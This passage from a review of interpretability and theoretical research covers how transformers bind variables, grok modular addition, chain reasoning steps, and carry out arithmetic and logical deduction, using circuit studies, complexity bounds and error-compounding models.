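Li and Webb repeated the experiment on a different task, based on Feng and Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). Feng and Steinhardt gave language models short passages about, for example, Alice, who lives in the capital of France, and Bob, who lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. They proposed that the model adds one tag, which they called a binding ID, to its vectors for "Alice" and "France" and a different tag to those for "Bob" and "Thailand".

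Their best evidence comes from experiments on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. Swapping the tags on the two countries reduced accuracy from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for questions about the second. When they also swapped the tags on the two people, so that the right pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors in place of the tags had almost no effect.

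In Li and Webb's version, a network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", with arbitrary tokens in place of the words, and has to answer "tall". The flip rate is how often it answers "friendly" after the researchers swap the binding ID at the final "Bob". This rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. Networks without attention again matched transformers.

Bias reduced the flip rate from 100% to 44%, a weaker effect than in the ABA puzzle. This makes sense, because knowing that a token is always a person doesn't reveal which attribute belongs to that person.

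*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how nine pretrained models retrieve bound items from lists longer than two pairs. Earlier work had suggested that models find the right group by its place in the list, for instance as the second group mentioned. With 20 groups, this positional mechanism worked well near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of behaviour in the middle. The models also used the item named in the question to find its partner, and followed a direct pointer to the answer. So a mechanism that researchers identify in a very small task can play only a minor part in what the same model does in a larger one.

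### Grokking, and the delayed shift to symbols

When Li and Webb kept training the networks with small vocabularies long after accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. They compare this with grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and learns to generalise only much later.

The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding on a dial. If the dial has 113 marks, numbered 0 to 112, then 100 plus 50 comes to 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the unseen ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

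By then the network had learned a general method. It represents each number as an angle and combines the angles with trigonometric identities, so that a candidate answer *c* to *a* + *b* gets a score close to a weighted sum of terms

cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113

for five values of *k*. At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. At other answers, the waves partly cancel. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others it slightly improved.

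Nanda and colleagues could then track the method during training. The network mostly memorised for the first 1,400 passes. The trigonometric circuit grew between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums barely changed. That accuracy then rose suddenly as the network lost what it had memorised. They attribute this to weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the network's weights and so favours the more efficient solution. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

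The general method may start to form even earlier. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition with so many wrong labels that the networks got only 0.4% of answers right. An idealised network built from the angles inside them was 95.8% accurate. On this view, grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present.

The delayed shift in Li and Webb's networks differs from grokking. Nanda and colleagues' network failed on unseen sums before it grokked, so its learning was visibly incomplete. Li and Webb's small-vocabulary networks were already solving new puzzles by a statistical shortcut, so their accuracy did not indicate the later change. The cause may also differ, because Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other regularisation, and Li and Webb used no weight decay. However, Li and Webb did use dropout, which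 randomly disables parts of a network during training and may have had a similar effect.

Larger networks also took longer to become symbolic after first solving the task. With 50 tokens, a two-layer network with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task. The 12-layer network solved the task much sooner, but its flip rate was 0% at that point and didn't rise until about 6.5 times as many training steps had passed. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut. If they are right, making a model bigger without making its data more diverse could delay a symbol-like mechanism.

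A network can also learn a general algorithm that isn't symbol-like. The trigonometric method, for example, depends entirely on which number each token stands for. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, prevented networks from relying on fixed meanings by training small transformers on arithmetic in which token meanings change from one prompt to the next. A prompt might include "dc = c" and end with "dp =", and the network has to work out that *d* leaves other elements unchanged, so the answer is *p*. These networks learned to use relations between tokens, such as this identity rule, instead of angles. They were also nearly perfect on algebraic structures they had never seen in training. Together with Li and Webb's bias results, this suggests that networks learn to ignore what a token is when that information stops being useful.

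### Many patterns and longer chains

Li and Webb suspect that their networks lacked the later stages of the circuit because they were trained on too few rules. A small study from January 2025 offers weak evidence for this explanation. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, trained tiny transformers on about 1,400 eight-slot patterns such as ABCABCAB. Each prompt filled one pattern with four different sets of digits, as in 12312312 and 45645645. The models were tested on predicting the final digit for patterns absent from training.

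One-layer networks failed. Four of the five two-layer networks reached at least 96% accuracy and the fifth got no higher than about 60%, while all five three-layer networks reached at least 98%. Al-Saeedi and Härmä found a head that attends from each slot back to the matching next slot in an earlier example. They call it an abstraction head, but it more closely resembles the symbolic induction heads of Yang and colleagues, which also line up examples slot by slot. Al-Saeedi and Härmä identified the head from attention maps and didn't switch it off to test whether the network needed it.

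These puzzles don't test the depth claim, because each requires applying a rule only once. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs in which variables refer to other variables. Given *k* = 2, *j* = *k* and *w* = *j*, finding the value of *w* takes three steps. Accuracy started at about 12%, jumped to 56% when the network learned to guess numbers from the first two lines, and later rose above 99.9%.

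By then, the network could follow a chain from variable to variable, and one of its heads worked on both the second and third steps, a small example of reuse within a single problem. But the network continued to guess from the first line and used the systematic method mainly where that guess would fail. When Wu and colleagues patched in a new starting value to trace its path, the signal was weaker in longer chains, and in four-step chains they lost track of it partway. The chains in training and testing had at most four steps, so the near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that the network could follow longer ones.

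The algebra networks were also weakest at chaining. Todd and colleagues report accuracies of 92% or more on problems that required copying, the identity rule or elimination, but only about 60% on those that required combining several facts into a new one.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines longer chains in a model that reasons in hidden states. The model performs a fixed number of extra internal steps before it answers, without writing them down. During training, it learns to imitate the internal state of a version that does write out its steps. Each problem repeats one operation, which multiplies the current value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. Starting from 7 with inputs 3 and 4, the values are 22 and then 39.

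For problems with two or three steps, the model computed the intermediate values in its hidden states. In the two-step case, patching confirmed that the answer depended on them. For problems with four to 31 steps, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values. Allowing up to 20 hidden steps instead of the usual six didn't produce a longer chain.

The arithmetic explains how the model could answer correctly without working through every step. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after dividing by 50 leaves only five possible values, so most of the information about the previous value disappears. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information like this. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs. When Liang and Pan changed 50 to 41, a prime number, every step preserved all the information. Accuracy then dropped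 sharply, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. These results show that a model can solve 31-step problems without working through 31 steps. They don't establish a general limit on reasoning in hidden states, because the main model had only three layers.

### A prediction for mathematics and planning

If the effect of diversity carries over to large language models, varied training should also favour general mechanisms in mathematics and planning. Mathematical writing has much of this variety. The letter *x* can stand for a number in one text and a point in space in another, so a model can't learn a fixed meaning for it. But the variety is uneven. Mathematicians nearly always use *n* for a whole number and ε for something small, which is a mild form of role-token bias. Substituting a value for a variable appears in many settings, whereas a rare proof technique may appear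 in only a few. A model could well have a symbol-like mechanism for substitution but rely on remembered cases for the rare technique.

For planning, the prediction depends on the task. Problems that keep changing the names and arrangement of objects should push a network towards tracking roles. Chess should do this less, because a given piece, such as a bishop, always moves according to the same rules.

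The networks in these experiments solved small puzzles, and most trained on a single task. None had to find a proof or choose a plan, so the experiments don't test whether the mechanisms scale to advanced mathematics or strategic planning. A large model trains on many kinds of data at once and then goes through further training. Li and Webb say it is unclear how the shift from shortcuts to symbol-like mechanisms unfolds under those conditions.

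## Theory: how far such mechanisms can be chained

The small networks in the controlled experiments mostly followed chains of three or four steps, and some answered longer problems without working through the steps. These results can't show whether transformers are unable to follow longer chains or whether training just didn't teach these networks to do so. Theorists separate the two possibilities by asking what a transformer could compute with perfectly chosen weights.

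### Symbolic programs compiled into weights

Paul Smolensky, who proposed the tensor product as a way to store structure in vectors, has since helped design an entire transformer that manipulates symbols. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) gave it prompts containing one worked example and the start of a new case. If the example turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated(a compiler, the program)", the network should turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased(a small black cat, my big dog)". This is harder than the ABA puzzle because each variable holds a whole phrase and the answer reorders the phrases. In the purest version all the symbols are random, so a network can't rely on their meaning.

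The researchers wrote their solution as a production system, a list of if-then rules that read and change a shared set of variables. Each rule checks whether certain variables have certain values and, if so, writes values into others. Two compilers, run one after the other, turn the program into the weights of a transformer:

| In the symbolic program | In the transformer |
|---|---|
| A variable | A set of directions in the residual stream |
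| The variable's value | A vector within those directions |
| A rule | The connections within one layer |
| Checking the rule's condition | Matching a query with a key |
| Carrying out the rule's action | Adding the retrieved value vector |

The retrieval heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama work in much the same way. Smolensky and colleagues also prove that their programming language is Turing-universal, which means it has a program for every function a computer can compute.

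A compiler set these weights, so the result shows that a transformer can hold an exact symbolic program, but not that training would produce one. Training starts from random weights and keeps whatever reduces the error on its data, which in Li and Webb's biased networks was a shortcut. Smolensky and colleagues say their work is about computability, not learnability.

Their transformer also differs from an ordinary one. Each attention head selects a single position instead of spreading its attention over many, and the model has no feed-forward layers, because the task requires copying symbols but not changing them.

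### What a single pass can compute

A transformer can act as a universal computer only if it is allowed to write as many tokens as the computation needs. In a single pass, it has a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what it can compute within that limit.

Theorists compare a forward pass of a transformer to a circuit of logic gates. The relevant class, TC⁰, consists of circuits with a fixed number of gate layers, whatever the input length. A gate may read any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote, which lets the circuit count. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length *n*, for example as *n*² or *n*³. If a transformer stores each number with roughly log *n* bits, circuits in this class can compute anything it computes in one pass.

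TC⁰ circuits are good at work that can be split into parallel parts. They appear unable to solve some problems in which each step needs the result of the last, such as tracking an object through an arbitrarily long series of moves. This limit is unproven because, as of August 2026, nobody had ruled out that TC⁰ circuits can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a limit that needs no unproved conjecture. Their task applies *L* functions in a row, each to the result of the one before. A transformer with *L* layers can't do this on a prompt of *n* tokens if the product of its number of heads, its head dimension and its bits of precision is at most

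*n*^(2^(−4*L*))

Adding one more layer makes the task easy, and so does writing down *L* intermediate steps. The proof establishes a limit in principle, but it doesn't rule out any realistic model. For two layers and a million tokens, the minimum size is about 1.06, and any usable transformer is far bigger than that.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different numbers of written steps add to what a transformer can compute. The second row below includes a later refinement that Kolaitis and Sengupta report.

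| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, but nothing that takes much more than *n*² time |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results assume idealised attention, split evenly among the best-matching positions, and a small change to how layers normalise their input. In the proof, the written text serves as a computer's memory. To read a memory cell, the transformer finds the last step at which the computer visited that cell and retrieves what it wrote there. This is dereferencing, so the kind of lookup that retrieval heads perform is central to general computation, provided that a model can repeat it often enough.

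### Five applications and 500

These limits concern inputs that grow without bound, but a real problem has a finite length. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and the prompt lists a series of swaps. A network that handled one swap per layer would need 5 layers for 5 swaps and 500 layers for 500 swaps. GPT-3 has only 96 layers.

A network can do better by combining swaps in parallel. Two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, and the network can work out that rearrangement for every neighbouring pair at once. This reduces 500 swaps to 250 rearrangements, then to 125, and after nine rounds only one remains. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough for *n* steps of any rule with a fixed number of states, where the brackets mean rounding up.

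*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies chains of the lookups that induction heads perform, in which each retrieved token becomes the next thing to look up. A transformer with log₂ *k* + 2 layers, rounded down, can complete a chain of *k* lookups.

| Method | 5 applications | 500 applications |
|---|---|---|
| One application per layer | 5 layers | 500 layers |
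| Chained lookups in parallel (Sanford and colleagues) | 4 layers | 10 layers |
| Any fixed-state rule in parallel (Merrill and Sabharwal) | 17 layers | 41 layers |
| One application per written step | 5 written steps | 500 written steps |

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so depth alone doesn't prevent it from applying such a rule 500 times in one pass. But the parallel method needs the whole list of steps at the start, and any two steps have to combine into something compact. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, if a standard conjecture is true, this much depth isn't enough for some problems. One is checking whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent, which is a basic kind of logical deduction and probably a better model of a proof than the cups are.

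The three stages of the circuit that Yang and colleagues found lie in the early, middle and late layers, so applying it once uses most of the model's depth. If the circuit supports long chains at all, it most likely does so through written reasoning, which lets the model use the same heads again in each new pass.

### Trained networks with and without written steps

Trained networks follow the theory fairly closely on a harder version of the cups problem, in which the network must find the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects. Each rearrangement is one of the 60 even ones, which form the group A₅. Merrill and Sabharwal found that networks with 6 to 24 layers needed about 4.8 more layers each time the list doubled in length, compared with 4 in their formula.

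He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on the same problem. Models that answered at once kept track of about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Models that wrote down the result of every step were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. Replacing the written steps with uninformative text reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is what guessing would give.

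Two of their other results show how far training can fall short of what is possible. For a different group with 60 elements, a shallow circuit can solve the problem perfectly, but networks without written steps learned only part of it and scored about 25% on the longest lists. Networks that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, did no better than chance. This is probably a failure of learning, since networks of the same depth could track about 30 steps without writing anything.

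Larger models depend on written steps too. Given the A₅ problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, the open model Qwen3-32B got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. Without its written reasoning, it got at most 3%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, replacing the reasoning with filler lowered four open models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points. Some of this loss may come from forcing a model to answer after meaningless text, which it rarely has to do. But the losses are so large that these models almost certainly don't solve most such problems in a single pass.

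### How errors add up

A model that can perform every step of a problem may still make mistakes. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.99, that chance falls from 95% over 5 steps to 37% over 100 and 0.7% over 500. To get all 500 steps right half the time, a model would have to average no more than about one mistake per 720 steps.

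Some models have done worse than this formula predicts. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on four rotations, which would imply 38% on eight, but it scored 29%, and none of the models tested got more than 7.5% on longer lists. So the individual steps seem to become less reliable as the problem grows. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), the pass rate of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain, which corresponds to a *p* between a third and a half.

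Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, gave a version of the argument that allows for recovery. Let ε be the chance that a step fails when its input is right, and *c* the chance that a step gives the right result even though its input is wrong. The result after *n* steps can be right in two ways: the previous result was right and the step succeeded, or the previous result was wrong and the model recovered. If *s*ₙ is the probability of being right after *n* steps, then

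*s*ₙ = (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁) = (1 − ε − *c*)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*

As *n* grows, *s*ₙ approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery happens only by luck, so that *c* is much smaller than ε and success falls exponentially to almost nothing. That assumption is reasonable for a model that never rechecks its earlier steps. But if ε is 1% and the model corrects a tenth of its standing mistakes at each step (*c* = 10%), success levels off at about 91%, however long the chain is.

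The formula *pⁿ* also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets every step wrong on 1% of problems and every step right on the rest has an average per-step accuracy of 99%, but its final answers are also right 99% of the time, however long the problems are. Per-step accuracy therefore doesn't determine how a model will do on long problems unless one also knows how its mistakes cluster.

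The multiplication experiments in *Faith and Fate* are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%, and their accuracy fell to near zero on larger numbers. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but it failed on larger ones, even when its training examples spelled out every step. Training it for much longer, in one case at a cost of $50,000, didn't help.

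They also examined the steps the models wrote. Most wrong results came from carrying an earlier mistake forward rather than making a new one. On four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the steps, which suggests that the model had partly memorized the answers.

Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer with the right weights could do all the tasks they tested. Their results therefore show what those particular models had learned, not a limit of the architecture. Language models have since refuted long-standing conjectures in mathematics, although some models' accuracy still collapses on puzzles that require many chained steps.

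### Checkers and retries

Suppose now that a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and that a checker tests each step and allows up to three tries. All three tries fail with probability 0.1³, or 0.001, so the step succeeds 99.9% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance of success is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Without the checker, it would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 30,000. The retries add little computation, since the model needs only about 1.1 tries per step on average.

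This calculation assumes a perfect checker. If the checker lets through one in ten wrong steps, each step is correct 98.8% of the time and success over 100 steps drops to 31%. A checker that rejected correct steps would also cause problems by using up tries.

It also assumes that the three tries are independent, which is often unrealistic, because a model that fails at a step once may fail in the same way each time. If the model cannot do 1% of steps at all, retries cannot raise its chance of completing 100 steps above 37%.

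The checker could be another language model, but He and colleagues point out that a transformer can reliably grade a step in one pass only if the step follows from a few earlier ones by a short computation. If a solution skips the hard part, the checker would have to work that part out itself. A proof checker doesn't have this limit because it is an ordinary program that verifies a formal proof against fixed rules. However, the model has to write out the proof in enough detail for the program to check.

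Even a perfect proof checker confirms only that each step is valid, so a model could take 100 valid steps and get no closer to the theorem. This problem is worse in planning, because the rules of a game determine whether a move is legal but not whether it is good. The reply to Dziri and colleagues is therefore stronger when the model already has a proof's outline and has to write it out than when it has to find the outline or choose a strategy.

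With a checker, a mechanism that works 90% of the time can be enough for a 100-step proof, so a long correct proof from a model that has one is weak evidence for the depth claim.

### The argument that data can't produce logical reasoning

*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, June 2026) makes a broader claim, that no amount of training data will give a machine-learning system the rigour of symbolic logic. Its test case is the syllogism, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Of the 256 forms of syllogism, 24 are valid. Dong and colleagues count a network as reasoning at the symbolic level only if it identifies every valid form and can construct a counterexample to every invalid one, including on inputs unlike its training data.

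The argument rests on two claims. The first is that training data can't teach a system to tell all 24 valid forms apart. From the two statements above, both "all A are C" and "some A are C" follow in traditional logic. A language model's probabilities for the next word sum to one, so it can't give "all" and "some" 100% each. The second claim is that learning to go straight from premises to conclusion gives a network conflicting goals. To recognise an object, it should fill in parts it can't see, but to reason logically it must add nothing to the premises. Dong and colleagues conclude that the limit applies to logical reasoning in general, because syllogisms underlie the rest of logic.

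The claim covers every system that learns from data, but the experiments cover only Euler Net, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano. Euler Net is a network that reads the premises from pictures of coloured circles. It scored 99.8% on its original test but only 56% on randomly drawn circles. After 19 rounds of extra training on its own mistakes, it reached 97.8%. GPT-5 judged 98% to 100% of the 256 forms correctly, depending on how the researchers wrote the terms, but it both judged and explained only 90% to 93% correctly.

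The first premise doesn't support the conclusion for language models. A model that splits its probability between two valid words gives a valid answer whichever one it outputs. Researchers can also ask a model about each conclusion separately. Dong and colleagues did this with GPT-5, which judged all 256 forms correctly when the terms were long random symbols.

Training doesn't always stop once accuracy reaches 100%, although they respond that it does and that a model therefore can't progress from correct answers to real reasoning. Nanda and colleagues' network learned its general method after it was already getting every training sum right, and Li and Webb's small-vocabulary networks also became symbolic late in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues even prove that learning from data can come arbitrarily close to a symbolic rule, although only for an idealised transformer that labels patterns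 and doesn't judge syllogisms.

The second premise describes a real weakness, because language models sometimes accept a bad argument when its conclusion is believable. But this doesn't prove that more or better training can't remove the weakness, and an image network's confusion over half-circles is weak evidence about language models. The argument supports only a narrower claim, that a perfect score on a finite test doesn't guarantee correct reasoning on every possible input.

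Computer-checked AI proofs may contradict a broader version of the argument, but they are irrelevant to the narrow one. A proof checker confirms one argument at a time, so a model could prove a hard theorem and later misjudge a syllogism. A model with a proof checker also isn't purely data-driven, because people programmed the checker's rules. Dong and colleagues don't discuss such combinations.

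The proofs contradict the broad version of the claim, that learned systems can't do advanced logical reasoning because they can't do syllogisms with complete rigour. The checker only accepts or rejects proofs, so the models had to find the steps themselves. The checker also provides the guarantee that Dong and colleagues think learning can't, so a model can succeed without containing an exact symbolic procedure.

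## Circuit studies of arithmetic, logic and mathematical reasoning

Of all the mathematical skills of language models, addition is the one that researchers have traced in most detail.

### Addition as a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a circuit of a few attention heads and the feed-forward layers accounted for 96% of the model's performance, averaged over the four basic operations. Addition needed only six heads. Three heads were used in all four operations. One copied the first number to the final position, one copied the operator, and one copied the second number.

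The feed-forward layers then did the arithmetic. Each of these layers contains thousands of units called neurons. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, which can make some answers more likely. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get the right answers.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even". Three of the Llama3-8B neurons that they describe fit the sum 87 + 77:

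| Neuron | Pattern it responds to | How 87 + 77 fits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, no. 10226 | Numbers up to about 100 | Both numbers are below 100 |
| Layer 17, no. 1463 | Numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5 | 87 is 85 + 2 and 77 is 75 + 2 |
| Layer 31, no. 2919 | Answers with 6 as the tens digit, especially those ending in 64 | The answer is 164 |

The layer 31 neuron's vector favours "164" above every other number, followed by "163" and "464". The other two neurons don't favour the answer directly, and probably supply features of the two numbers that later layers use. The model outputs 164 because that number gets the most support in total, not because any single neuron determines the sum.

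Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The loss was only partial because each problem fits several rules. When the model got a problem wrong, it still had enough relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

### Addition as rotation

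Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a mechanism much closer to an algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models stored each number as a position on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, a model would move around each circle by both amounts, much like the small networks trained on modular addition.

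| Part of the representation | 87 | 77 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial with 2 marks | 1 | 1 | 0, so the answer is even |
| Dial with 5 marks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dial with 10 marks | 7 | 7 | 4, so the last digit is 4 |
| Dial with 100 marks | 87 | 77 | 64, so the last two digits are 64 |
| Line | 87 | 77 | About 164, which rules out 64 |

On the dial with 10 marks, for example, 7 is at 252 degrees. Two turns of 252 degrees come to 504 degrees, which is one full circle plus 144 degrees, the position of mark 4.

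In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 moved the two numbers to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 built the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 converted it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's internal state for a number with their idealised version, the replacement preserved 86% of the original's effect on the right answer. Deleting only the circular and linear components of that state did about as much damage as deleting all of it.

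The missing piece is the rotation itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities such as

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

but they couldn't isolate this calculation. They also say that rotation may be only one of several methods that a model uses together. The representation of the sum had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

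### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to remainder 2 after division by 5 corresponds to one mark on the dial with 5 marks, and one that responds to answers ending in 64 corresponds to one mark on the dial with 100. Much of the bag of heuristics could therefore be the rotation mechanism observed one neuron at a time. The remaining dispute is whether the neurons form one procedure or a loose collection of rules. A true rotation should work equally well for every pair of numbers, while a collection of rules can fail for some pairs.

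*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a position in between. It identifies 28 neurons in one feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition. These neurons fall into separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for one dial. Individually the neurons look like heuristics, but together they perform addition systematically.

Neither account needs to hold for every model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained on addition from scratch may or may not develop dials, depending on how they split numbers into tokens. Numbers that span several tokens force the model to solve modular sums, which produces dials. When each number is one token, several strategies work, and whether dials develop depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training.

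As in the small networks trained on modular addition, the calculation isn't symbol-like on either account, because it depends on which numbers the neurons receive. The heads that fetch the numbers fit the definition better, since each copies whatever number is in its slot. The model also separates looking up values from calculating with them, as a symbolic program does. But every prompt that Nikankin and colleagues used had the same four-token layout, so the heads might be tracking a position in the text rather than a role.

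### One adder for several tasks

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it stores the months in a circle and could in principle count around it. It uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

Patching gives this result causal support. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant internal state from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, these patches produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month. When they patched from a sum into a month question instead, the model named the matching month about as often as it answers month questions correctly without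 a patch.

This is the clearest evidence of reuse in arithmetic, although the reused part is an adder and not a symbol-like mechanism. For questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the patched state still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. This shows how a short chain of steps can break, since the model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month.

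*Assign and Add* (2026) studies a small transformer that learned modular addition with both numbers and letters that stood for numbers. Just before the final feed-forward layer, its internal state for a problem with letters closely resembled its state for the same sum in numbers. So the network seems to look up the variables first and then use one adder for both kinds of problem, as the reuse claim would predict for algebra. But this is a small network trained for the task, and nobody has shown that a large language model does the same when solving equations.

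### Propositional logic

Logic problems depend on variables more than sums do, because a letter has no truth value until the prompt assigns one. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 20,000 pairs of problems covering 11 rules of logic. In a typical problem, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model has to say whether C is true. It is, because B is false. The paired problem makes B true, which makes C false. About half of the problems need two steps.

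The researchers studied two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Replacing the activity for one part of the prompt with an average did the most damage in the early layers for the stated facts, in the middle layers for the logical expression and in the late layers for the question. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

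Patching also suggested that the model looks up a variable's value. In the middle layers, the causal effect moved from the token that gives the variable's truth value to a token that mentions the variable. Chen and colleagues interpret this as attention heads fetching the value, which would be the kind of dereferencing that retrieval heads perform in the ABA puzzles. They randomised the variable names, so the model couldn't rely on a letter having a usual value.

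These results extend the evidence for symbol-like lookup from patterns to logic, but they reveal little about longer chains of reasoning, since no problem needs more than two steps. They are also less convincing for Llama and Mistral than for the Qwen3 models. When the facts came first, the Qwen3 models answered both problems in a pair correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Random guessing would give 25%. Chen and colleagues analysed only the pairs answered correctly, so many of those from Llama and Mistral could be lucky guesses.

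### Deductive steps in written reasoning

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied longer chains of inference that a model writes out. Each problem gives some facts, represented by letters, and rules such as "if A, then D". The model follows worked examples in the prompt and writes one inference at a time until it reaches the answer.

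At each step, the models were least confident about which known fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. To find the attention heads behind these choices, the researchers changed a fact or rule so that a different choice became correct, and patched activations between the two versions. In five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, patching about 3% of the heads restored nearly all of the original preference for a fact or rule. For the decision to stop adding facts, patching the same share restored roughly 60% to 85% of the original preference.

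Next, they switched off about 3% of each model's heads, chosen to cover all three decisions. The share of correct inference steps fell almost to zero, from about 65% for Qwen3-8B and 50% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models generally still produced text in the right format, but the reasoning was wrong. Switching off random heads in the same layers did much less harm.

The same heads mattered on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, two reasoning benchmarks written in ordinary sentences. Without them, the model phi-4 scored 35% and 41%, close to chance. This is meaningful reuse, because the researchers had found the heads on problems made of letters.

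The heads' general function is less clear. With prompts in a natural style, scores on ProntoQA fell to nearly zero, well below chance for true-or-false questions. In one example, the damaged model could no longer read the facts in the prompt. Some of these heads may therefore help a model read its prompt on any task. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell, though by less. Nguyen and colleagues add that setting a head's output to zero can put a model into an unusual state, which may explain some of the damage.

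The heads contribute to one step after another, as they would if a model extended a short mechanism by writing down its results. That fits the depth claim, but confirming it would require measuring how reliably the heads work as the chain gets longer.

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models develop "iteration heads" when they write out their reasoning. These heads attend to the last result written and carry it into the next step. The survey also cites a study in which models that didn't write out their steps often answered two-step factual questions through a direct association between the start and the end, without representing the item in between. Removing questions that allowed this shortcut cut performance to about a third.

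### Combining rules in a formal proof

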